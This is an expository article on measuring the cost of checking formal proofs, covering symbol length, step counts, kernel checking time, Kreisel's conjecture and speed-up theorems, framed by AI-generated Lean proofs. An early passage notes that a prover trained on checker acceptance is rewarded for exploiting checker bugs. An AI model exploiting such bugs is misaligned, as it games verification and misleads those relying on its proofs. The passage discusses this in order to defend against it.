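# Symbols, steps or time: how to measure the cost of checking a machine-generated proof

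## What can be counted when a proof is checked

A formal proof is written in a language so precise that a computer program can check every step against a fixed list of rules. AI systems now write such proofs in bulk. OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics alone runs to 26 million lines, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026). Nobody is going to read that much, so the usefulness of the proofs depends on how much work it takes to check them some other way. One can count that work in symbols, inference steps, computing time or hours of a person's attention, and for a single proof these counts can differ by factors of many thousands.

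A proof system consists of a fixed set of axioms and inference rules, together with a procedure that decides whether a given text is a valid proof. A checker is a program that carries out this procedure. Many checkers work on data that look nothing like a textbook proof. Such data are called a certificate, which is anything attached to a claim that lets a checker confirm the claim without finding the argument for it. Formal proofs are certificates, and so are two factors greater than 1 of a large number, which certify that the number is not prime.

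In July 2026, work with the AI system Claude Fable led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that was much easier to check than to find. The conjecture stated that a polynomial map from complex n-dimensional space to itself has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant built from its derivatives is a nonzero constant. The counterexample is an explicit map in three dimensions. To check it, one computes the determinant, which is −2, and then evaluates the map at (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). All three points land on (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification". The determinant of a generic map of that degree has 1,329 unwanted coefficients that would all have to vanish, and Tao thinks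 brute force is very unlikely to find a map where they do. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the map independently in the proof assistant Isabelle, without needing to know how Fable had arrived at it.

This independence matters most when the prover is an AI system that people have little reason to trust. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book about the proof assistant Lean, calls the underlying design rule the "de Bruijn criterion". Under this rule, the search for a proof may be arbitrarily complicated and buggy, provided that its output goes through a small checker. The trusted base is everything that must still be correct for an accepted proof to deserve belief, such as the axioms, the checker and the hardware.

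Most current AI provers write in Lean. The official Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user, and it classes un-reviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A model trained with a reward whenever the checker accepts will be rewarded for exploiting a bug in the checker just as it is for a correct proof. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, warns in his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that "reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut." The cost to measure is therefore that of a check whose result does not depend on trusting the prover.

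### Doubling 1 twenty times

Suppose a property P holds of 1, and whenever it holds of x it also holds of x + x. In symbols, the premises are P(1) and ∀x (P(x) → P(x + x)). Let t be the term we get by doubling 1 twenty times, first to 1 + 1, then to (1 + 1) + (1 + 1), and so on. The task is to prove P(t).

The proof begins with the two premises and then uses two lines for each doubling. The first line instantiates the general premise at the current term. For the first doubling, this gives P(1) → P(1 + 1). The second line applies modus ponens, the rule that derives B from A and A → B, to get P(1 + 1). Twenty doublings take 40 lines, so the proof has 42 lines including the premises. This total is its step count, the number of lines or inferences regardless of how long each line is.

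Symbol length, the number of symbols in the whole written proof, gives a very different result. Doubling a term of s symbols joins two copies of it with a plus sign, so the new term has 2s + 1 symbols, and n doublings of 1 produce a term of 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 symbols. For n = 20 that is 2,097,151 symbols, not counting brackets. The 42 lines contain 10,485,781 symbols in total, an average of about 250,000 per line.

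Nearly all of this text is repetition. A computer can store the 1 once, store 1 + 1 as a plus sign with two pointers to that 1, store the next term as a plus sign with two pointers to the previous one, and so on until it has stored t in 21 nodes. This structure is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). The DAG size of a proof, or of a term inside it, is its size when every repeated part is stored once, and its tree size is its size when every repeated part is written out in full at each use. Each further doubling adds one node to the DAG of t and roughly doubles the tree.

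Lines can repeat as well as terms. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, distinguishes proofs in sequence form, where a line can serve as a premise any number of times, from proofs in tree form, where each use of a line needs its own derivation. Turning a sequence into a tree can make a proof exponentially larger. The proof here grows only from 42 lines to 61, because the only line it uses more than once is the general premise, which has to be written out for each of its twenty uses. The waste is all inside the formulas. A figure for "tree size" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a node.

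| Count | n doublings | n = 20 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the proof (step count) | 2n + 2 | 42 | 62 |
| Lines when the proof is a tree | 3n + 1 | 61 | 91 |
| Symbols in the whole proof (symbol length) | 5·2ⁿ⁺¹ + n + 1 | 10,485,781 | 10,737,418,271 |
| Nodes of t as a tree | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 | 2,097,151 | 2,147,483,647 |
| Nodes of t as a DAG | n + 1 | 21 | 31 |

Checking time is the computation that the checker performs before it accepts or rejects, and it depends on which of these objects the checker works on. If it works on the written text, it has to compare a term on one line with the copy on another, symbol by symbol, at each modus ponens, so it ends up reading all ten million symbols. A checker that works on the graph only has to check that two lines point to the same node, which takes a few operations however large the term is.

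Human reading time is the time someone needs to understand or audit a proof or its statement. It depends heavily on notation. At ten symbols a second, reading t written out in full would take 58 hours, while reading the phrase "1 doubled twenty times" takes a moment. A person also doesn't need to work through all twenty doublings, because anyone who has followed two of them knows how the other eighteen go and is satisfied within a minute.

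The theorem P(t) grows along with its proof. Written out, P(t) has 2,097,152 symbols, and the whole proof, of which P(t) is the last line, is only about five times as long. The length of a proof has to be compared with the length of its theorem in the same notation. A 42-line proof of a two-million-symbol theorem seems remarkably short only because lines and symbols are different units. Writing t as the seven-digit number 1,048,576 would shorten the theorem, but it would also produce a different formula, whose proof would need extra lines to establish that the numeral and t denote the same number.

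### Why symbols bound time and steps do not

The standard definition of "easy to check" comes from Cook and Reckhow's *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (1979). It concerns tautologies, the formulas of propositional logic that are true whatever truth values their variables take. Cook and Reckhow define a propositional proof system as a function f that maps strings of symbols onto the set of tautologies and that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the input. If f(x) = y, then x is a proof of y. Since all values of f are tautologies, nothing false has a proof, and since f is onto, every tautology has at least one.

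Ordinary logical calculi fit this definition if f maps a list of formulas to its last formula when every line follows by the rules, and maps every other string to a fixed tautology such as p ∨ ¬p. Invalid strings then count as proofs of p ∨ ¬p, which does no harm because p ∨ ¬p is true. Krajíček, in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, also gives an equivalent version that is closer to how people talk about checkers, in which a polynomial-time test decides whether a given string proves a given formula.

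The link between symbols and time is now immediate. If the polynomial p bounds the running time of f, then checking a proof of n symbols takes at most p(n) steps. In the other direction, a checker that reads the whole proof needs at least n steps. For such a checker, symbol length and checking time bound each other up to a polynomial. Pudlak requires a polynomial-time check of every formal notion of proof, in first-order logic as well, and notes that the size of a proof corresponds to time in complexity theory. (The counterpart of memory, on the same account, is the smallest blackboard on which a lecturer could present the proof, keeping each lemma up until its last use.)

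"Up to a polynomial" allows large differences, though. In the theory, n steps and n³ steps count as equivalent. For a proof of a million symbols, on a machine that performs six billion steps a second, n steps take a fraction of a millisecond and n³ steps take more than five years.

The condition on f is also necessary, because without it proofs could be empty. A checker given only a formula with n variables could try all 2ⁿ assignments of true and false. It would accept exactly the tautologies, and the proofs would have length zero, because all the work would go into running time, which a count of symbols does not measure. So the bound holds only for polynomial-time checkers.

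Cook and Reckhow also compared a proof's length with the length of the statement it proves. They called a proof system polynomially bounded if every tautology has a proof whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the tautology. They showed that such a system exists exactly when NP = coNP, which roughly means that whenever the "yes" answers to a kind of question have short certificates, the "no" answers do too. They conjectured that no conventional propositional system is polynomially bounded. If they are right, each of these systems has some tautologies whose shortest proofs are very long.

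Step count does not bound checking time the way symbol length does. The doubling proof has 2n + 2 lines, but a checker that reads its text needs time exponential in n. In *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs*, Krajíček and Pudlák (1988) observe that the number of symbols is trivially an upper bound on the number of lines, and that a bound in the opposite direction is much harder to get. They attribute this difficulty to function symbols such as +, which allow one line to contain an enormous term. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof with a prescribed skeleton of inferences. Adding the length of the conclusion to the step count works for the doubling proof, whose conclusion contains the longest term, but not for a proof whose long terms appear midway and are gone by the last line.

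### From a Lean file to the kernel

In Lean, the first two doublings look like this:

```
theorem two_doublings (P : Nat → Prop) (h1 : P 1) (h : ∀ x, P x → P (x + x)) : P ((1 + 1) + (1 + 1)) := by
  have h2 : P (1 + 1) := h 1 h1
  exact h (1 + 1) h2
```

A person or a language model types this source text, which can be measured in characters and lines. The commands `have` and `exact` are tactics, which build parts of the proof. These two do very little, but a single word of source can also start a long search. During elaboration, Lean runs the tactics and turns the source into a proof term, the complete formal object. Here it amounts to `h (1 + 1) (h 1 h1)`, the general premise applied at 1 and then at 1 + 1. The measure for this stage is running time, for which Lean has a deterministic unit of work, the heartbeat. Tree size and DAG size measure the proof term. Aryal treats each node of the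 term's tree as one step of the proof. He stores every distinct subterm once and counts it as often as it occurs, which gives exact sizes even for trees far too large to write down. The kernel, a small trusted program, then checks the proof term against the rules of Lean's logic, and its running time is checking time in the strict sense. It receives only the term, not the tactics, so it should reject a bad term produced by a faulty tactic.

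The guarantee in Cook and Reckhow's definition does not extend to this kernel, which must decide whether two expressions are equal under the logic's computation rules. That computation can be far longer than the expressions themselves. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* acknowledges that the type checker can even be made to run forever, although its developers know of no case except in code written for that purpose. Size is a poor guide to checking time in less extreme cases too. On Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of checkers for Lean, the official kernel takes 35.5 seconds to check one 1.2-megabyte test file and 0.38 seconds to check another of 3.6 megabytes.

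A checking time also means little without the name of the checker. In the arena's round of late November 2026, the official kernel took 33.7 minutes to check mathlib, Lean's main library, while a checker called nano-lean checked the same proofs in 63 seconds. The arena calculates these processor times from the number of instructions executed, at a fixed rate, so the gap does not come from a faster computer. Both checkers gave the right verdict on all 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs in the test suite.

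A kernel cannot determine whether a formal statement means what its reader thinks it means. The Lean Language Reference treats that as a separate question from whether the theorem has a valid proof. For `two_doublings`, a person has to read the first line and can leave the other two to the kernel. De Moura's *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI* lists reading definitions and understanding theorem statements among the tasks left to humans. In a larger development, a person still has to read the final statements and the definitions they use. These make up the audit surface, and its length may be unrelated to the size of the proof terms.

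## Symbol length against step count in first-order logic

Limiting the number of symbols in a proof also limits the number of lines, but as the doubling proof showed, a proof with few lines can still have very many symbols. Most of what logicians know about how far line count limits symbol count concerns first-order logic, in which "for all" and "there exists" range over individual objects such as numbers. Lean's logic is richer, but it also allows very large terms.

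### How large the lines can get

Krajíček and Pudlák studied the question for LK, a standard calculus for first-order logic due to Gerhard Gentzen. Each line of an LK proof is a sequent A₁, …, Aᵢ → B₁, …, Bⱼ, which means that if all the formulas on the left hold, at least one on the right does. They asked how many symbols are needed to prove a sequent of m symbols that has a proof with k lines.

If the language has no function symbols, 2^(m + O(k)) symbols are enough, where O(k) means at most a constant times k. Inference rules depend only on the outer parts of formulas. If no rule in a proof takes a subformula apart, one can usually replace it with something trivial such as y = y, as long as one replaces every copy. *On the Number of Steps in Proofs* (Krajíček, 1989) uses this idea to show that a statement B with a k-line proof also has a k-line proof in which no formula nests its connectives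 and quantifiers more than c·k levels deeper than B does. The constant c depends only on the proof system. The bound is exponential because a formula nested d levels deep can have about 2^d parts.

The argument fails when the language has function symbols, because terms can nest as well and the rules can force them to grow. One example uses 21 properties P₀, …, P₂₀. The premises are P₀(1) and the twenty formulas ∀x (P₀(x) → P₁(x + x)), ∀x (P₁(x) → P₂(x + x)) and so on up to P₂₀. The goal is ∃x P₂₀(x), which means that something has the last property. One proof proceeds as in the doubling example until it reaches an instance of P₂₀, then infers ∃x P₂₀(x). It has 62 lines, including the premises.

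Now erase the terms and keep only a record of which rule produced each line from which earlier lines. This record is the skeleton of the proof. Let u₁, …, u₂₀ be the erased terms at which the proof instantiated the general premises. Modus ponens needs the left side of each implication to be identical to the formula proved just before, so the terms have to satisfy

u₁ = 1, u₂ = u₁ + u₁, u₃ = u₂ + u₂, …, u₂₀ = u₁₉ + u₁₉.

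Unification is the task of finding terms that make such pairs of expressions identical. These twenty short equations have exactly one solution, in which u₂₀ has 1,048,575 symbols. The whole proof has more than ten million symbols, although the goal has only four, not counting brackets.

A proof with a different structure avoids the large terms by proving ∃x P₀(x), then using that to prove ∃x P₁(x), and so on. At each stage it introduces a name a for something that has Pᵢ, infers that a + a has Pᵢ₊₁, and concludes that something has Pᵢ₊₁. This proof has 102 lines and fewer than a thousand symbols, while the proof with large terms has fewer lines but over ten thousand times as many symbols.

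The claim ∃x P₁(x) appears in neither the premises nor the goal. An LK proof uses a rule called cut to introduce an intermediate claim like this, which it proves and then uses. Without cuts, every formula in a proof is an instance of some part of the final sequent, so only the terms are unknown, and Krajíček and Pudlák can bound the terms' depth by analysing the unification algorithm. Their bounds for a sequent of m symbols with a k-line proof are given below. The two for cut-free proofs hold for sufficiently large k and m.

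| Kind of proof | Symbols that suffice |
|---|---|
| No function symbols | 2^(m + O(k)) |
| No cuts, function symbols with one argument | k³m² |
| No cuts, function symbols with up to c ≥ 2 arguments | c^(km) |
| Cuts and function symbols | a tower of 2s of height O(k + m) |

A tower of five 2s is 2 to the power 65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Krajíček and Pudlák left open whether a tower of some fixed height would suffice.

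The tower appears because cuts make it much harder to recover the terms from a skeleton. The formula in a cut vanishes from the conclusion, so one may have to substitute one unknown term into another. For example, an unknown term T may have to satisfy the condition that replacing the variable a by S(a) in T gives S(T). The solutions are a, S(a), S(S(a)) and so on, one for each natural number. Krajíček and Pudlák used further equations of this type and a binary function symbol to make one such term represent the sum or the product of two others. Their equations can therefore express any polynomial equation in natural numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide which of those have solutions.

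They used this to prove that no algorithm can decide whether a statement has a proof with a given skeleton. It also follows that no computable function of k and m bounds the size of the smallest proof with a given skeleton. To get a computable bound, one has to restructure the proof. Krajíček and Pudlák did this by eliminating the cuts, which produces the tower in their bound.

### Searching for a proof of at most k symbols

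A computer can find out whether a formula has a proof of at most k symbols by checking every string of that length or less. First-order logic has infinitely many variables, but k symbols can include at most k of them and their names don't matter, so the list of strings is finite, though exponentially long. Buss (1995) proved in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* that the problem is NP-complete, even for propositional logic. An algorithm that solved it in time polynomial in k and the length of the formula would therefore show that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked certificates can be solved in polynomial time.

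Kurt Gödel had asked about this problem in a letter to John von Neumann in March 1956. The letter came to light only around 1989, and Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that it can be seen as the first formulation of the question whether P equals NP. Gödel considered a machine that decides, for any first-order formula F and number n, whether F has a proof of n symbols. He wrote ψ(F, n) for the number of steps the machine needs and φ(n) for the largest value of ψ(F, n) over all formulas F. This maximum exists because a proof must contain the formula it proves, so the machine can reject any formula longer than n symbols without reading to its end. Gödel wanted to know how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine.

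He stated that φ(n) is at least c·n for some constant c. If φ(n) were no more than about c·n or c·n², he wrote, the consequences would be "of the greatest importance". One could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem. The machine could then do all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from setting up the axioms. For n = 10,000, an ordinary computer takes a small fraction of a second to run n² steps. If φ(n) grew exponentially, the idea would be useless, because even a two-symbol alphabet gives 2^10,000 strings to try, a number with 3,011 digits.

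Gödel thought it quite possible that φ(n) grows slowly. He thought that generalising the proof that first-order logic is undecidable would give no better lower bound than c·n. He also knew of other finite problems where N trials can be reduced to about log N steps, such as computing quadratic residue symbols by the law of reciprocity. Since the problem is NP-complete, growth as slow as he imagined would mean that P equals NP.

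The 1995 paper also proves Gödel's lower bound, and Buss (2021) outlines the argument in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. Suppose a machine M answers the question in fewer than δn steps, for a suitable small constant δ. Buss constructs a formula F stating that M does not accept F within δn steps, such that if F is true, it has a proof of at most n symbols. If M accepts F, then F is false and has no proof, so M is wrong. If M rejects F, then F is true and has a proof of at most n symbols, so M is also wrong.

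Keeping the proof of F that short is hard because a full record of M's tapes after every step would take far too many symbols. Buss divides the tapes into blocks of about log n cells and records the computation only at intervals of roughly log n steps, using terms to encode the contents of the blocks. Buss also confirms Stephen Cook's conjecture that even a nondeterministic machine, which can guess, cannot solve the problem in time that grows more slowly than n/log n.

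Buss also gives an informal argument against Gödel's optimism. Mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines, whether they work together or separately, and some of this difficulty can be put in the form "does this formula have a proof of n symbols?" for moderate n. Buss concludes that no fast general method can answer that question. The argument depends on its first premise, which is a judgement from experience. Successes of AI provers don't directly refute the argument, because φ(n) is a maximum over all formulas, and a prover can do very well on the theorems people care about even if φ(n) grows exponentially.

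### Searching for a proof of at most k lines

The exhaustive search fails when the limit applies to lines. Most calculi have an axiom scheme such as P → (Q → P), where P and Q may be any formulas, so there are infinitely many one-line proofs. Another common scheme is ∀x P(x) → P(t), where t may be any term. A limit of k lines still allows only finitely many skeletons, because there are finitely many rules and finitely many ways to connect k lines. According to Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Rohit Parikh introduced skeletons for this purpose in 1973 under the name "proof analyses". One can go through the skeletons one at a time, but one must then decide whether any formulas and terms fit each skeleton.

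Buss (1989), in *The Undecidability of k-Provability*, proved that k-line provability is undecidable for LK. This does not follow from the undecidability of skeletons alone, since a formula that has no proof with one skeleton may have a k-line proof with another. Buss showed that for every set X of natural numbers that a program can list, there are a formula A(x) and a number k such that A(n) has an LK proof of at most k distinct lines exactly when n belongs to X. Some of these sets have no algorithm for deciding membership, so k-line provability has none either. Gödel had measured length in lines in his 1936 paper on how stronger axioms shorten proofs. If he had also done so in the letter, the machine he described could not exist for LK.

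Buss starts from m equations in v unknown terms, of a kind whose solvability no algorithm can decide. He builds from them a formula that is always valid and has a routine proof of v + 30m − 2 lines, with a 23-line block for each equation. If the proof uses terms that satisfy an equation, the cases in that equation's block take a common form, and the block needs only 22 lines. A common solution to all the equations therefore shortens the proof to v + 29m − 2 lines. Buss spends most of the paper showing that the formula has no proof that short unless such a solution exists.

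So every formula in the construction has an easy proof, and the undecidable question is whether it has one that is m lines shorter. The difficulty lies in the exact count. Buss points out that removing the cuts from a k-line proof gives a proof whose line count is at most a tower of O(k) 2s, and for cut-free proofs the k-line problem is decidable. An algorithm can therefore distinguish formulas with a k-line proof from formulas with no proof with fewer lines than that bound.

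The exact systems matter for all of these results.

| Question | System | Answer | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a proof of at most k symbols? | First-order logic, and even propositional logic | Decidable, NP-complete | Buss |
| Is there a proof of at most k lines? | LK, with or without equality axioms, with a unary and a binary function symbol and enough binary relation symbols | Undecidable | Buss |
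| Is there a proof of at most k lines? | LK without cuts | Decidable | Farmer |
| Is there a proof of at most k lines? | Arithmetic with the successor function as its only function symbol | Decidable | Parikh |
| Is there a proof with this skeleton? | LK with a constant, a unary and a binary function symbol | Undecidable | Orevkov; Krajíček and Pudlák |

Buss expected his technique to adapt to many other first-order calculi but did not claim a theorem about them. His proof relies on details of LK, for instance that a quantifier rule adds or removes only one quantifier at a time. In a later survey of Parikh's work, he lists as an open problem whether, when the language has a binary function symbol, k-line provability is undecidable for every formulation of first-order logic by finitely many schemes.

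### Kreisel's conjecture

Much of this work grew out of a question about Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. *k-Provability in PA* (Santos and Kahle, 2021) uses a version with seven axioms about 0, the successor function S, addition and multiplication, plus an induction schema that supplies an axiom for every formula. The number n is written as S…S(0), with n copies of S.

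A conjecture named after Georg Kreisel is that PA proves ∀x A(x) whenever there is a fixed k such that PA proves each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on in at most k lines. Buss was unsure whether Kreisel had conjectured this or only posed it as a problem. The converse is easy, since each instance follows from ∀x A(x) in a fixed number of further lines. The question would be pointless if k limited symbols instead of lines, because A(n) has more than n symbols if x occurs in A, so no fixed number of symbols could be enough for every instance.

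Parikh proved the conjecture in 1973 for a version of PA in which addition and multiplication are relations. This version has no term x + y, and instead uses a three-place formula to state that z is the sum of x and y. The only function symbol is S, so every term is 0 or a variable preceded by some number of S's. Fitting terms into a skeleton requires solving equations such as ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ = ℓ₃, where each ℓ counts the S's in a term. Since there are only finitely many skeletons of at most k lines, a formula about n that involves addition but no multiplication can express "A(n) has a proof of at most k lines".

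Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition alone, proves every true statement in its language. If all the instances have k-line proofs, Parikh's system can therefore prove that they do. It can also prove that any statement with a proof of bounded logical complexity is true, and ∀x A(x) follows from these two facts. The same analysis shows that the numbers n for which A(n) has a k-line proof are always the union of a finite set and finitely many arithmetic progressions. By Buss's theorem, in LK with a binary function symbol, these numbers can form any set that a program can list.

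Parikh's argument fails in ordinary PA, where + and × are function symbols. Tsuyoshi Yukami showed that PA can prove every true equation n + m = p between numerals in a fixed number of lines. As Krajíček and Pudlák note, it follows that PA can also prove "n is even" for every even n in a fixed number of lines. So infinitely many instances can have proofs with few lines without reflecting a general truth about all large numbers. This does not refute Kreisel's conjecture, because the odd instances have no proofs. For theories with finitely many axioms, by contrast, Krajíček and Pudlák proved that a k-line proof of B(n) for a single large enough n can be turned into a proof that B holds of every number from some point on.

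Hrubeš (2007), in *Theories very close to PA where Kreisel's Conjecture is false*, came closer to a refutation. One of his four theories is PA with an added symbol for subtraction, where x − y is 0 whenever x is smaller than y. PA can already define this operation, so the symbol adds no new theorems in the old language, but it makes enough new short proofs possible for the conjecture to fail. Another of his examples adds a function symbol with no axioms about it. MathWorld's *Kreisel Conjecture* lists only a special case as proved for PA in its usual form. Matthias Baaz announced a full proof in the 1980s, and in 1993 Baaz and Pudlák published one for a much weaker theory with restricted induction.

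### Every theorem in three lines

A method due to William Craig can reduce the number of lines further without changing what is provable. It replaces the axioms of arithmetic with all formulas of the form A ∧ (S…S(0) = S…S(0)), where both sides of the equation have the same number of S's and this number encodes a proof of A in the old system. A program can recognise such an axiom by decoding the number and checking the proof. Every theorem A then has a three-line proof: the new axiom, the logical axiom that a conjunction implies its first part, and A by modus ponens.

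Kreisel's conjecture is false in this system. For each n, PA proves that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, and the new system proves each of these statements in three lines. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem neither system proves the general statement that no n encodes such a proof.

To keep out systems like this, Parikh required arithmetic to have finitely many axiom schemes and rules, with only simple restrictions on what one may substitute into them. Krajíček observes that if more complex restrictions were allowed, a single scheme could admit any formula that is a theorem. Every theorem would then have a one-line proof, and no program could check whether that line is correct.

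Symbol counts are much harder to manipulate in this way. Craig's axioms contain the entire old proof in coded form, so the three lines are at least as long as the proof they replace, and exponentially longer if numbers are written as strings of S's. A step count means little unless the rules of the calculus are also known. If one prover needs 50 steps for a theorem and another needs 500, the difference may come entirely from what each system accepts as a single step.

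Some measures based on symbols also depend on a convention. Li (2025), in *On the Time Complexity of Feasible Proofs*, defines such a measure for PV, a theory of arithmetic in which every function is computable in polynomial time. A standard translation turns a single PV proof of a general equation into a propositional proof for each input length n, and Li defines the time complexity of the PV proof as the size of these propositional proofs as n grows. For PV proofs of the same length k, this can range from about k·n to n raised to a power exponential in k. The translation must be fixed because, as Li points out, one that padded every propositional proof to the largest size possible for a given k would make the measure just a complicated restatement of the original proof's length.

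## How stronger axioms shorten proofs

Craig's three-line proofs come from rewriting a theory's axioms without adding any theorems, and they have fewer lines but no fewer symbols. Adding an axiom that the old ones don't imply can reduce the number of symbols too, and no computable function bounds the reduction. Kurt Gödel announced the first result of this kind in 1936. Logicians call such a result a speed-up theorem. A speed-up is a gap in length between the shortest proofs of the same statements in two proof systems.

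### A sentence about its own proofs

Choose a large number N and let G be the sentence "G has no proof in PA of fewer than N symbols". Gödel's method of coding formulas as numbers lets us write G, including its reference to itself, in the language of arithmetic. If we write N in binary, the length of G is a constant plus a small multiple of log N. If we wrote N as a string of S's instead, G would have more than N symbols, and so, trivially, would its proofs.

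Suppose G had a proof of fewer than N symbols. PA can carry out the checker's computation on any particular proof, so PA would also prove that G has a proof this short. But that is the negation of G, so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, G has no proof that short and is therefore true.

PA can also prove G. With an alphabet of b symbols, there are fewer than bᴺ strings of fewer than N symbols, and PA can confirm by a finite computation that each one is not a proof of G. Together these confirmations prove G, but this proof, like every proof of G in PA, has at least N symbols. Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, suggest taking N above 10⁸⁰, a crude estimate of the number of particles of ordinary matter in the universe. The proof would then be too long to write down, even with one symbol on each particle.

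We can shorten the proof by adding the axiom Con(PA), which states that PA is consistent. PA can carry out the general argument for G, proving that if PA is consistent, G is true for every N. With the new axiom, we can then prove G for a particular N by substituting that number. The general argument has a fixed length and the substitution adds a few copies of N, so the length of the whole proof is a constant plus a multiple of log N. Raising N from 10⁸⁰ to 10¹⁶⁰ lengthens it from 266 binary digits to 532, so the proof with the new axiom grows by a few hundred symbols or so, while the minimum for PA alone rises from 10⁸⁰ symbols to 10¹⁶⁰.

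Exhaustive search is the easiest proof of G to describe, but PA has much shorter ones. Let Con(n) be the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. Proving Con(n) by searching through all strings takes exponentially many symbols, but Buss recounts that Pudlak found proofs whose length is only proportional to n. These proofs define truth for formulas of at most n symbols and show that a proof of that size can't lead to a false formula. Pudlak also proved that, in a suitable formalisation, PA needs at least about n/(log n)² symbols to prove Con(n), so his proofs can't be made much shorter. G can be derived from Con(n) for a large enough n, so G has a proof of length polynomial in N.

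### Beyond every computable function

Replacing N by f(n), where f is a fast-growing computable function, gives larger gaps. The sentence then contains a short program for f, so it stays short even when f(n) is enormous. By the same argument, PA needs at least f(n) symbols to prove the sentence, while PA with Con(PA) needs at most c + d·log n, for constants c and d that depend on f.

Let h be any increasing computable function. Take f(n) = h(n) + 1 and choose n so large that c + d·log n is less than n. The shortest proof in the stronger theory then has fewer than n symbols, and the shortest proof in PA has more than h(n). So for every computable h, there is a statement whose shortest proof in PA has more than h(m) symbols, where m is the length of its shortest proof in the stronger theory. Royer (1989), in *Two recursion theoretic characterizations of proof speed-ups*, uses this property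 to define when one system is "speedable" over another, and measures length in characters, not lines.

Axioms other than Con(PA) give the same kind of speed-up. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, proved that adding a new axiom A to a theory T does so whenever no algorithm can decide which statements follow from T and the negation of A. If T contains a modest amount of arithmetic, this condition holds for every A that T doesn't prove.

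Pudlak's proof takes a few lines and uses statements of the form "A or B". With A as an axiom, "A or B" follows at once, whatever B is, so its proof is hardly longer than A and B themselves. Suppose some computable function limited how much longer proofs become without the axiom. Then whenever T proves "A or B", it would have a proof below a length one can calculate, and a program could find it by searching. But T proves "A or B" exactly when B follows from T and the negation of A, so the program would decide whether B follows from them, which no algorithm can do.

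This argument contains no self-referential sentence. It also doesn't show which B to choose, and the short proof of "A or B" doesn't depend on what B is.

### When length means steps

Gödel's own theorem measures proof length in lines. If G is changed to "G has no proof in PA of fewer than N lines", one can still argue that it is true, but PA can no longer prove it by exhaustive search. Infinitely many proofs have that few lines, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* also points out, and the search for k-line proofs fails for the same reason.

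Gödel compared systems of arithmetic of different orders. In first-order arithmetic, variables range over numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. Each system can define truth for the sentences of the system below it and prove that the lower system's theorems are all true, so it can also prove that the lower system is consistent. Gödel stated that for every computable function f, infinitely many theorems of the lower system have a shortest proof there that is longer than f(n), where n is the length of the theorem's shortest proof in the next system up. He announced this result in two pages and never published a proof.

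In 1952, Andrzej Mostowski proved the version of Gödel's claim that measures proof length in symbols. Parikh and Krajíček proved the version for steps in languages whose function symbols take only one argument, which excludes + and ×. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of the version for steps in arithmetic with both as function symbols.

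For each order i, there is an infinite list of theorems of ith-order arithmetic and a number k such that (i+1)st-order arithmetic proves every theorem on the list in at most k steps. No fixed number of steps is enough for all of them in ith-order arithmetic. So no function, computable or not, can bound the number of steps needed in ith-order arithmetic in terms of the number needed in (i+1)st-order arithmetic. The speed-up can't be unbounded in this way when proofs are measured in symbols, because only finitely many sentences have proofs of at most k symbols.

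Buss proved this for Hilbert-style calculi, which derive formulas from axiom schemes using a few rules such as modus ponens. The language may have + and × as its function symbols, or a symbol for every primitive recursive function. The theorem also covers a wider class of systems that Buss calls weakly schematic, in which every tautology and every generalisation of an axiom may serve as an axiom. This rules out the possibility that the speed-up arises only because the weaker system handles propositional logic inefficiently.

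One of Buss's two proofs uses sentences asserting that their own proofs need many steps. The other, loosely based on a method by Richard Statman, avoids self-reference. Buss remarks that statements like Con(n) don't seem to work when proof length is measured in steps. In 2021 it was still an open problem how many steps PA needs to prove that it has no n-step contradiction, and the answer depends on the formalisation. For instance, the expected lower bound can fail if all true equations for sums and products of numerals are axioms.

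Pudlak reports an example by Matthias Baaz that links unbounded speed-up to Kreisel's conjecture. PA proves each of Con(1), Con(2), Con(3) and so on, but not the general statement that Con(n) holds for all n, which amounts to Con(PA). With the general statement as an axiom, every instance follows in the same small number of steps. If PA alone could prove every instance within some fixed number of steps, Kreisel's conjecture would imply that PA proves the general statement. So if the conjecture is true, the number of steps PA needs grows without limit.

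### Are the long proofs only for artificial statements?

Calude and Staiger admit that a sentence like G is not particularly interesting arithmetically, and "A or B" with an irrelevant B is hardly more interesting. If speed-up affected only statements like these, it wouldn't matter to anyone checking proofs of ordinary theorems.

Harvey Friedman found an example that doesn't mention proofs, and Craig Smoryński described it in *The Varieties of Arboreal Experience* (1982). It concerns finite rooted trees. One tree embeds in another if, roughly, the second contains a copy of the first, possibly with extra vertices along the edges. Friedman's statement is that there is a number n such that, in any sequence of n trees where the kth tree has at most k + 10 vertices, some tree embeds in a later one.

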